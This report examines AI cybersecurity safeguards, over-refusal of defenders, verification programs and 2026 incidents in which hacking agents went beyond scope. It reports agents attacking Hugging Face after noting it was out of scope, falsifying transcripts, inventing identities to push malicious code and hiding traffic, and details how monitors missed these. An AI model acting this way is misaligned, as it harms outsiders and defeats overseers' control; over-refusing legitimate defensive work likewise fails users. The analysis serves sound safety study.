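AI companies try to stop misuse partly by training the model to refuse and partly by running a separate misuse classifier, a program, often itself an AI model, that checks whether requests or answers belong to a forbidden category. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to build such safeguards. The developer writes a detailed policy, then trains the system on examples that people or other AI models have produced to fit it.

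According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic's policy for its public model Fable 5 sorts security work into four groups, which run from benign uses through dual uses with low risk and dual uses with high risk to prohibited uses. Classifiers block the last two. Anthropic prohibits uses such as ransomware and data theft because, it says, they help attackers far more than defenders.

When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, an Anthropic manager said the company was being deliberately conservative. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that the service sent some blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and might also send legitimate security work there. Anthropic has said that making cybersecurity safeguards both strong and precise enough is a major challenge.

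Like ATT&CK labels, these groups describe kinds of work and not whether the owner of the target has agreed to it.

Linder and colleagues propose a more detailed way to judge a request, developed with security practitioners. Their experts rated requests on five properties: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise it would take, how much the answer would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for such things. Checking a private codebase for common flaws contributes little to an attack. Writing working exploits as well contributes meaningfully, and a model that also finds victims online and runs the exploits against them carries out nearly all of the attack.

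The experts ignored the user's stated purpose. To explain why, Linder and colleagues describe two requests for identical actions with different introductions. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other, although the technical result would have been the same.

Ignoring a user's stated purpose entirely probably goes too far. People seldom pretend to be criminals, so a user who says she wants to rob a company has given strong evidence against herself. A classifier can reasonably count that against her while giving no credit to users who claim good intentions, since such a claim is almost no evidence.

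Linder and colleagues acknowledge that their method assesses each request alone, so it can miss a serious attack made up of minor requests, as the 2025 campaign illustrates. They recommend controls that assess requests together, and suggest giving users more freedom as the company verifies more about them.

### How Scale AI scores a conversation

Classifiers act while a service is running, whereas graders judge recorded conversations, often to test a model before its release. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains how Scale AI, which sells such tests, does this. Its graders score the user's request and, separately, how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm.

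Graders score the request before they read the response, so that the harmfulness of the response doesn't affect how malicious the request looks. When they score the response, they consider what the user would still have to supply. Someone who receives an explanation of an attack must still write the code and find a target, while someone who receives working code only needs a target. Graders also score the conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that add up to a working tool count as a working tool.

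Scale's graders give no credit for a user's claim to be a penetration tester and score the request on what it asks for. The scores for the request and the model's response together determine how serious a failure is. If a model supplies a working scanner, Scale rates the failure as medium when the user asked to check her own code and critical when she named a target.

This example shows how hard it is to keep claims out of the score. Graders usually can't confirm that the code belongs to the user, so "my own code" is also a claim. A real penetration tester has to name a target because her client hired her to attack one. The request score is therefore useful for finding dangerous answers but not for telling testers from attackers.

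In September 2026, Scale ran 1,849 human-written prompts against six models. An AI judge marked a violation when an answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst performer was an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, with violations on 44% of the prompts, or about 810. Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the two best stayed below 1%, or at most 18 violations each.

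Scale has a commercial interest in showing that models need this kind of test, and its customers include the laboratories that build leading models. The prompts were also single messages, although Scale advises testing models as coding agents because attackers use them that way. A low violation rate doesn't show good judgment by itself, since a model that refused everything would have a rate of zero. Oathout and colleagues therefore count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. They test for this by writing one topic in four ways and checking whether the model's caution rises with the risk.

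### How often models refuse defenders

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), also mostly from Scale AI, measured this second kind of failure in *Defensive Refusal Bias*. They analyzed 2,390 conversations from a competition in which American students defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the three models refused 12.2% of them. Refusal rates ranged from 6.6% for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

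The models most often refused requests for some of the most useful defensive work. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system, which means changing its settings to make it more secure, and 34.3% of those about analyzing malicious software, but none about reading logs. These figures include polite deflections, such as advice to consult a professional, as well as outright refusals.

Stating authorization seemed to make refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned it, such as those saying the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such statements with people trying to trick them. Another possible explanation is that students mentioned their role more often when asking for something sensitive. When the researchers removed the statements from refused requests, the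 refusal rate for the same set of tasks fell to 13.7%. This supports their explanation, but some of the fall could be chance because a model's answers vary from one run to the next.

The samples are also small. The published percentages imply that only about 130 conversations mentioned authorization. The most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate when such a statement appeared alongside words like "exploit", seems to come from about ten conversations. All three models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current services.

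A later experiment had almost the opposite result. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs with four models in which the researchers described the work as authorized penetration testing, and none of the models kept refusing. The tasks and models were different, so both results can be right. Neither is reassuring, because in both cases the models were responding to a statement they could not check.

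Models may do better when the authorization comes from a source the user doesn't control. *SudoBench* (2026) tests AI agents whose surrounding software supplies authorization details, such as whether the system has confirmed the caller's identity and which permissions it has granted. An AI judge read 500 correct refusals by ten models and found that 71.8% cited these details. Another 10% gave unrelated reasons, and the rest were unclear. The sample contained only successes, so it doesn't show how often the agents ignored the details, and a model's stated reason may not be its real one. Still, the result is some evidence that models can use a record of permission when they have one.

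### Checking who the user is

Anyone can claim to be a penetration tester, so companies have begun to ask for evidence that is harder to produce. On October 6, 2026, Anthropic expanded its verification program for security professionals from one level of access to three. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's safeguards interrupt members less often, and how much freedom members get depends on their tier.

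OpenAI introduced a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. It now has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, which OpenAI offers in addition to ordinary access.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Individuals and organizations |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Penetration tests, red teaming, writing exploits | Organizations, for up to 75 users |
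| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, checking fixes | Individuals and organizations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Penetration tests, red teaming, writing exploits | Organizations |

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a government identity document and may have to take a live photograph. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can show a recognized accreditation or a recent credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, have two certified testers, and provide a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organization for Specialized Access.

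Some uses stay blocked in every tier, including mass destruction of data, extortion, physical damage, election interference and denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable, often by flooding it with traffic. Anthropic also prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent. It can apply these rules without judging who the user is, but they also rule out some authorized work. For example, a shop might well pay a tester to test whether its website could survive a flood of traffic. An earlier version of the safeguards, described in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, also offered no self-service way to unlock uses such as writing ransomware.

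Members normally have to let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. This gives the company a longer record of activity to examine, which matters because it detected the 2025 campaign through sustained activity. Organizations that already have an exemption for certain models can still use the program internally without retention. OpenAI warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that its most permissive models might come with limits for customers whose data it doesn't keep, and for those who reach the models through another company's platform, where OpenAI may know less about the user and the purpose.

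Admission can greatly change how many requests a model completes. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a logon or combining several exploits. With ordinary safeguards, OpenAI's general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. Daybreak Blue removed the outer layer of screening, but the rate rose only to 2.0% because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialized model available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. These figures measure compliance with requests that ordinary models mostly refuse, so they exaggerate the difference a typical defender would notice.

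### A verified tester can still lack consent

A passport shows who someone is, and an accreditation shows that a firm does penetration testing, but neither shows that the owner of a particular server has agreed to a test. A verified tester who attacks her client's supplier without the supplier's consent has the same passport and accreditation as when she does authorized work.

Both companies recognize the difference in their rules. OpenAI tells members that the program doesn't authorize activity on systems they neither own nor have explicit permission to test. Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems will authorize each test in advance. Teams make this promise about future tests when they apply, so it doesn't prove consent for each target.

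Work for clients needs a separate approval from Anthropic. The firm must describe how its service runs and name a company officer who signs off. The firm applies once per service rather than once per client, so a firm with an approved testing service could take on a new target without applying again.

Training a model to respect limits doesn't solve this problem either. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a model trained to stay within the scope researchers set. This should help honest testers keep their agents off the wrong machines, but a dishonest user can include somebody else's server in the scope.

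### The case for verification

OpenAI argues that the risk of a security model depends on both who uses it and what it can do. The same answer can help a defender or an attacker, so a company that knows nothing about its users has to apply one level of caution to both. Verification lets it be stricter with unverified users and more helpful to people whose work it has checked.

Suppose 1,000 people want help breaking into a named system, and 950 are authorized testers and 50 are attackers. If 80% of the testers and 10% of the attackers pass the checks, the program admits 760 testers and five attackers. Attackers make up 5% of the applicants but only about 0.7% of those admitted. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an imperfect check can be worthwhile. The drawback is that the program turns away 190 legitimate testers.

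Checks can also deter attackers, because someone who has handed over a passport is easier to find. This probably works better against criminals acting alone than against a state, which can issue its own documents or put pressure on a real testing firm. Another October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists, as one reason for turning down an applicant, the risk that somebody could compel the organization to share its access.

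### People the programs leave out

Independent testers have the strongest complaint. A freelancer with a signed contract and twenty years' experience can't apply as an individual for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, although those tiers are meant for penetration testing. A bug bounty hunter with the owner's published consent can still be limited to the defensive tiers. These rules use membership of an organization as a substitute for trustworthiness. Membership is easier to check, but a client can authorize a tester who doesn't belong to an organization.

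In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders were experiencing high refusal rates across leading models. Approved users still meet some refusals. By late 2026, Anthropic said high demand was delaying its reviews for Red Team Access beyond the two-week target, so a tester on a ten-day contract could finish the job before hearing back.

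Another objection is about who decides. In its June article, Axios described the two companies as a new center of power in cybersecurity, since they help decide which defenders get the most capable tools and also earn money from access. OpenAI had written in April that it did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it preferred objective checks. Identity checks fit that aim fairly well. Anthropic also considers factors that require more judgment, such as the legal environment an organization works in and whether it mainly serves military or police customers, and an honest applicant may be unable to change either of these.

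### Stolen accounts and dishonest members

A verified account is more valuable to a thief, so individual members of OpenAI's program must log on with a hardware security key, a physical device that can't be guessed like a password. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that those who don't comply return to ordinary access. Anthropic requires organizations in its two higher tiers to use logon methods that resist fake websites, replace access keys at least every seven days and carry out background checks.

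Such measures make remote theft harder, but they do little about a member who is already logged on. An employee of an approved firm could use the model against a former employer, and checks of her account, device and job would find nothing wrong. Nik Kale argues in *The waitlist is not the control* (2026) that a vendor's approval doesn't mean a business is ready to use such a model, which suggests that firms need their own controls. OpenAI recommends that members specify which systems and actions they have authorized, and use the model's permission settings to enforce those limits. These limits also guard against mistakes by the AI agent, such as the attacks on outside systems during evaluations in 2026.

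Companies can avoid part of the problem by not giving users direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run a powerful model in the background and return only a specific result, such as a security alert or a suggested patch. Users who can't instruct the model have much less opportunity to steer it toward an attack. This suits people who want to fix their own software, but it is little use to a penetration tester, who needs to try the attack.

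### Attackers who use other models

Attackers can also avoid these programs by running an open-weight model. Scale's 44% result shows that at least one such model gives usable help far more often than the closed models do. A refusal does not stop an attacker who can get an equally good answer elsewhere. Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals therefore burden defenders more than attackers, since defenders in large organizations often have to use approved services.

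However, the answer elsewhere may not be as good. Scale measured how often models gave harmful help but didn't test whether they could carry out a long intrusion against a defended company. The group behind the 2025 campaign took the trouble to deceive a closed model, which suggests it saw some advantage in using one. As open-weight models improve, that advantage may shrink, and restricting access may offer less protection.

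Using a hosted service also exposes an attacker to the provider's monitoring. Anthropic could detect the campaign, ban the accounts and warn the organizations because it processed the group's requests. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no AI provider would have seen the requests, and the targets would have had to discover the intrusions from their own logs.

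## AI agents that attacked systems outside their scope

In 2026, AI agents in authorized hacking exercises attacked unrelated people and companies. The agents chose these targets themselves. Unlike users who falsely claim to be testers, the people who started the exercises didn't want to harm outsiders.

AI developers and governments run exercises to measure how well a model can hack. Most are capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent has to break into a target computer and retrieve a piece of secret text called the flag. The organizers had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking to see what the models could do. The agents had permission to attack the target but not anyone else's systems, because the organizers could consent only for machines they controlled.

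### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to break into a program through one particular flaw. Agents were told that they should use only that flaw and that any other approach would fail, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

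OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents could install software from a package store on its internal network. Many were stuck on tasks that had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents discovered they could leave each other messages in the package store, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. About 1,200 agents joined the exchange, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

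The agents had already worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into their targets. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts, the records of their reasoning and actions, to see whether they had used the right flaw. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about this grader. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

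Between July 10 and 13, agents used exposed user credentials and previously unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

Many of the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. A few agents refused to join.

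One agent hesitated because its instructions covered the exercise's target but not Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote in its reasoning, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!", and went ahead. The second agent had no right to consent for Hugging Face, just as a manager has no right to consent for another company's servers. A tester who trusts a letter from such a manager has some reason to think it valid, but this agent had just correctly stated that its instructions didn't cover Hugging Face.

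Hugging Face detected the intrusion and contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible. On July 19 an alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal network, and the next day OpenAI's investigators connected it to Hugging Face. Deconfliction, or asking testers whether the activity is theirs, could not have helped Hugging Face during the attack. The people running the test didn't know where their agents had gone, so they would probably have denied in good faith that the activity was theirs.

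OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. Analysts often close an alert once they trace it to an authorized test. The responders identified the test correctly, but that didn't establish that the agents were staying within its limits.

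METR's findings are the best outside evidence on any of these incidents, but they have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied on AI agents to read most of the text. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model which had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. METR did not notice the model lying but could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, apparently in small experiments. A transcript is weaker evidence of what an agent did if the agent can alter it.

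### Four incidents at Anthropic

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it reported on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August the company found a fourth while gathering transcripts for METR, which has agreed to investigate all four. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

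All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag challenges built by the same outside firm, Irregular. The instructions told the agent that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake let it reach the internet. The instructions didn't list the systems in scope or restrict where the agent could look for the flag.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the agent did to outsiders | How it ended |
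|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | It accidentally cut off its own target | Broke into a machine, collected passwords and read one person's details | It used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It couldn't find the flag on a fictional company's system | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name, downloaded user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
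| Claude Mythos 5 | It discovered that it could reach the internet | Published malicious software that ran on 15 machines, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's system | It recognized a real company and stopped |

The Opus 4.6 agent tried to give up when it lost its target, but the command for ending the task didn't work. It tried to end the task seven more times during the run. The Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four separate runs, and in each one the agent mistook the same real company for the fictional one.

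Mythos 5 made the most effort, spending hundreds of steps trying to get an account it needed on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Early on, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the software on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems correctly gave the year as 2026.

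None of the affected organizations is known to have reported the intrusions. The two that Anthropic had reached by late July had not noticed them. PyPI's automatic defenses removed the malicious software in less than an hour, but by then it had run on outside machines. The Opus 4.6 attack happened in January, so Anthropic took about seven months to find it.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

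In its *Incident Report*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge on simulated networks, using seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This implies that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%) included out-of-scope actions, compared with one of the 35 Sol runs (about 3%). The other five models took no such actions in their 44 combined runs.

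In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

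The agents had instructions to solve the challenge but none against deceiving outsiders. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed one. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. This can't be the full explanation, because other agents had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly and still went out of bounds.

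On July 28 AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and ended all the runs within an hour. The unsanctioned actions had begun on July 25, and monitoring had detected the agent's attempt to hide its traffic, not the deception. The project's maintainer did better with less information, refusing the change because the code was malicious. The maintainer didn't need to know who was behind the accounts or whether they belonged to a test. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but notes that it was sometimes narrowly avoided.

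### Replaying the transcripts

Investigators can come close to replaying an AI agent's decision with one fact changed, which they can't do with a human suspect. Anthropic's researchers cut a transcript just before a harmful step and let the model continue from there. They repeated this many times because a model's output varies between attempts. They also edited the transcript, for example by adding a warning, and compared the results. When a replay ran for several steps, another AI model simulated the responses of the outside computers. A separate model then judged whether the agent had taken the harmful step.

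Anthropic used this method to find out why Opus 4.7 had attacked the real company. The researchers added either more evidence that the company was real or a sign that the agent lacked permission.

| Added to the transcript | Agent only read pages or data | Agent changed data, scanned or tried to get past a logon | Total acting against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
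| A registration record showing a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | about 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second column includes reading public pages, so the totals count some behavior that wouldn't normally be an intrusion. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays in each condition. If so, the difference between 69% and 67% is too small to be meaningful, but the fall to 23% is much too large to be chance. A result of zero in 48 would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

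Further proof that the company was real made no difference because the model had already described it as real in its reasoning. The model had inferred permission because it could reach the company from the exercise's network and the company shared a name with the fictional target, but neither fact is evidence of consent. In the replays, the model questioned who owned the system or whether it had authorization only 1.5% of the time.

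The researchers also paused the transcript and asked the model whether it had authorization. It answered yes 75% of the time and was otherwise unsure. In one exchange it put the probability that it was authorized at 95%. When the researchers then asked who had granted the authorization, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. The transcript already contained the information the model needed, but the model did not apply it until the researchers asked these more specific questions.

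The agent should also have stopped based on its own estimates. On average, it estimated a 25% chance that the system belonged to a real company unrelated to the exercise. If attacking an outsider is even four times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, an agent should stop once that chance passes 20%.

Mythos 5 responded differently. When it was about to commit to publishing the malicious software, its output stated that the internet was or might be real in about 11% of replays. Stronger evidence that the internet was real raised that share to 88%, but the model still took the out-of-bounds action in about 45% of replays, as before. Only an explicit statement that the server was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the software in 22% of replays.

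Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the exercise's scope was the last thing it read, and in 40% when three more steps of its own work followed the reminder. It never stopped without a reminder. The researchers suspect that a model's recent actions create momentum that leads it to continue despite an instruction. They saw the same pattern in the transcripts from Opus 4.7 and the internal model.

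These replays are better evidence about what causes such attacks than about how often they would happen. Each replay starts with a long record of the agent's earlier work, so some of the bad behavior may come from continuing what it was already doing. The made-up responses may also differ from those of real computers. The drop from 69% to 23% is more trustworthy than either number alone, because the same AI judge scored both conditions and its errors matter less in a comparison.

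### Anthropic's revised account

In July Anthropic wrote that its incidents were closer to failures of the test setup and its operation than to failures of alignment, the training of a model to behave as people intend. The models had written that the systems they attacked were part of a simulation or the exercise, and the company largely accepted that they believed this. It called this false belief arguably reasonable because their instructions stated that they had no internet access.

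Anthropic withdrew much of this in its September assessment. It conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now thinks the models were reckless and showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that let them continue.

The strongest evidence for bias came from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1% of its steps during the run. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but this doesn't prove that it secretly knew the systems were real during the run. Tools that examine a model's internal activity gave weak hints of unstated doubt, which Anthropic considers inconclusive.

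Replays also suggest that the most encouraging result in the July account was partly luck. The internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own after recognizing a real company, which made Anthropic cautiously optimistic. When researchers replayed up to ten steps from that moment, the model backed off only 5.5% of the time, though it might still have stopped later.

Courts treat a defendant's account of his intentions as evidence to weigh against his conduct. In its first account, Anthropic did too little to weigh its models' stated intentions against what they did. The revised account makes the models look worse, which is some reason to trust it, but Anthropic was still assessing its own products.

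### What the monitors recognized

Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the transcripts of the three incidents it had reported in July. Its cyber classifiers would have stopped every run near the start because the instructions openly describe a hacking exercise, so Anthropic also tested three versions of them on the agents' actions alone. Each version flagged more than 40% of the steps in every transcript, including many from before the agent reached the internet.

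The classifiers recognized attacks but not when an attack moved from the exercise to an outsider. They could have protected the outsiders only by also blocking the authorized exercise, and Anthropic doesn't use them in such tests because they flag so much. The company doesn't give separate rates for the steps before and after the agent left the exercise, so the scores may have risen somewhat afterward. If a classifier flagged 40% of steps inside the exercise and 50% outside it, a flag would be only 1.25 times as likely outside. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the agent had left the exercise should then raise that estimate to about 24% after a flag.

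Another monitor, the auto mode in Claude Code, checks each action an agent proposes while working unattended. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that this last run looked unusually like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, and Anthropic had set the monitor not to block the intended activity in such exercises. Like other exceptions for tests, this one can cause the monitor to miss an attack that uses the same methods on an outsider.

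A third monitor, which reviews transcripts afterward, would have flagged the internal model's run, but probably only because the model eventually identified and described the harm. Anthropic thinks the harm may be hard to detect from the rest of the transcript. The company also found that an agent's stated reasoning can mislead a monitor.

Anthropic's newest monitors reliably caught the behavior in these incidents. They watch for agents that probe the limits of their isolated environment or unexpectedly reach the internet. This works when an exercise allows no internet access, because any contact is then a violation. It would have worked less well in AISI's tests, where agents could use the internet to download tools. A monitor there would have needed information about which outside contacts the test allowed.

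OpenAI also had a monitor that might have helped, but it wasn't running on the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company had used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitoring in its investigation. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had responded better than they did on June 27, when they already knew that agents were doing something unexpected and let the run continue.

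### Containment or alignment

Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed off from the internet as intended. The same is probably true of the attack on Hugging Face, which depended on flaws in OpenAI's package store. On this view, the main failure was containment: the organizers put capable hacking agents in poorly isolated environments, gave some of them false information or impossible tasks, and failed to watch them.

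Some of the experiments support the view that an agent's circumstances have a large effect on what it does. When Anthropic's researchers gave the internal research model a working way to quit without penalty, it abandoned the task in every replay within four steps of learning that its target was gone. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests.

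A containment failure doesn't explain AISI's incident well, however. The agents never broke out of their isolated machines, and AISI had deliberately given them internet access. That access let the agent contact the project's maintainer but gave it no reason to deceive anyone. Models also behaved very differently in the same tests. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs, while five other models never did. These results may overstate the difference between models, because some agents reused accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left online.

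Anthropic built a simulated exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1, 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary exercise.

There is also some evidence that training made a difference. Anthropic had removed from Mythos 5's training some tasks that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle, partly because they seemed to make it lazy, and now thinks this was a mistake. A version trained on a wider set of such tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), while the released version averaged about 4.1. The test measured reasoning in simulations, not attacks on real outsiders, but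 it points to a cause that better containment wouldn't remove.

It is less certain whether the newer models have really improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether these models behave better because of their training or because they can tell they are being tested. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. The results therefore can't show what these models would do if they mistook the real internet for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

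Both containment and alignment failed in 2026, but to different degrees in different incidents. The early Opus 4.6 agent repeatedly tried to quit an impossible task but had no working way to do so, which was mostly the organizers' fault. The agents that attacked Hugging Face after writing that it was out of scope are much stronger evidence of misalignment, as is the Mythos 5 agent that invented people to deceive a stranger. Opus 4.7 falls in between. Its replays suggest that it would have obeyed a clear prohibition, which nobody had given it. But it had recognized a real company with real users, and a competent human tester would have stopped and called the client.

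## Giving the monitor a record of what is authorized

A tester might call her client before attacking another machine to check whether its owner has agreed. She can't find this out from her screen or the trace, but the answer is usually in a contract, a ticket or somebody's memory. A monitor with a record of what is authorized can compare it with the trace, which is easier than judging intent. It only has to check whether the account was allowed to scan that server at that time.

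### What each record proves

| Record | Who issues it | What it can prove | How it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | The client's management and the testing firm | The signers agreed to these methods, systems and dates | It is too broad, or the signer had no right to consent |
| Change ticket | An administrator, with a manager's approval | The company planned this piece of administration | A thief using the administrator's account writes one |
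| Registered source address | The testing firm | The traffic came through the firm's connection | An intruder takes over a machine behind it |
| Temporary test account | The client's IT staff | Somebody used a logon created for the test | A thief steals the password, or nobody closes the account |
| Signed statement of scope | A manager with a digital signing key | Nobody has altered the text since the key's holder signed it | A thief steals the key, or the owner has withdrawn consent |
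| Telephone confirmation | Somebody who runs the test | That person says the activity belongs to the test | The person is guessing, misinformed or an impostor |

The rules of engagement are the closest of these to the owner's consent, and the testing records get most of their value from them. A registered address, for example, means little unless it belongs to an authorized test. An intruder could add a server to a copy of the rules and email it to an analyst, so analysts should get the document from the client's own files, not from the person they are checking. Even a genuine document may leave unclear who had the authority to consent, as in the Iowa courthouse dispute.

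Change tickets record what administrators are authorized to do, as rules of engagement do for testers. A ticket for the finance server move might name the administrator, the old server, the new provider's address and a weekend in March. A monitor could check each of these details. A ticket for "server maintenance, March" would cover almost anything, including the extortionist's work. Companies can make false tickets harder to create by requiring approval from a second person, since a thief would then need two accounts.

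A testing firm's whole staff may reach the internet through one registered address, so traffic from that address could come from a tester assigned to another client.

The client can set temporary accounts to expire. If the tester's contract ends at midnight and her account expires at the same time, she can't log on with it at 00:10, and nobody has to decide what her late activity means. But an expired account won't necessarily end a session that is already open or stop a scan that needs no logon.

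A digital signature lets anyone with the signer's public key check that a statement of scope is unaltered. It doesn't show whether the signer still works for the company. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that checks a permission against the organization's current record of who may authorize what, and repeats the check each time someone relies on the permission. The system then issues a credential that works only once. A manager who left on Friday could not authorize a test on Monday, as long as someone had updated the record. But if the record wrongly listed a supplier's servers as the company's own, permission to test them would still pass every check.

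### The eight steps with a stated scope

Suppose the manufacturing company's rules list the tester's account, her source address and her working hours. She may query the directory, scan six listed file servers, run commands on them and use any credentials she finds there. She may also copy the finance folder, but only to one server her firm has rented.

| Steps | What the monitor can now check | What remains open |
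|---|---|---|
| 1–2: logon and directory query | Whether the account, address and hour match the rules | Whether the tester is using her account |
| 3–4: scan and remote command | Whether every server is on the list | Whether she ran the command |
| 5: reading stored credentials | Whether the rules allow this on that server | What the reader will do with them |
| 6: administrator logon | Whether the password was in the backup job she read | Whether somebody else knew it too |
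| 7: archiving the finance folder | Whether the rules cover that folder | Why the person wants it |
| 8: sending the archive out | Whether it goes to the rented server | Who can open it there |

The extortionist's logon and directory query may still go unnoticed, because he is using an ordinary staff account and staff do both. At step 3, however, his account starts scanning file servers, and no authorized test or ticket covers the scan. A monitor that blocks such scans would stop him five steps before the data leaves.

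The administrator's ticket covers his inventory scan and the transfer to the new provider. It probably doesn't cover step 5, because nobody expected him to need a lost password. He may well have the authority to retrieve it, but an analyst would have to ask his manager.

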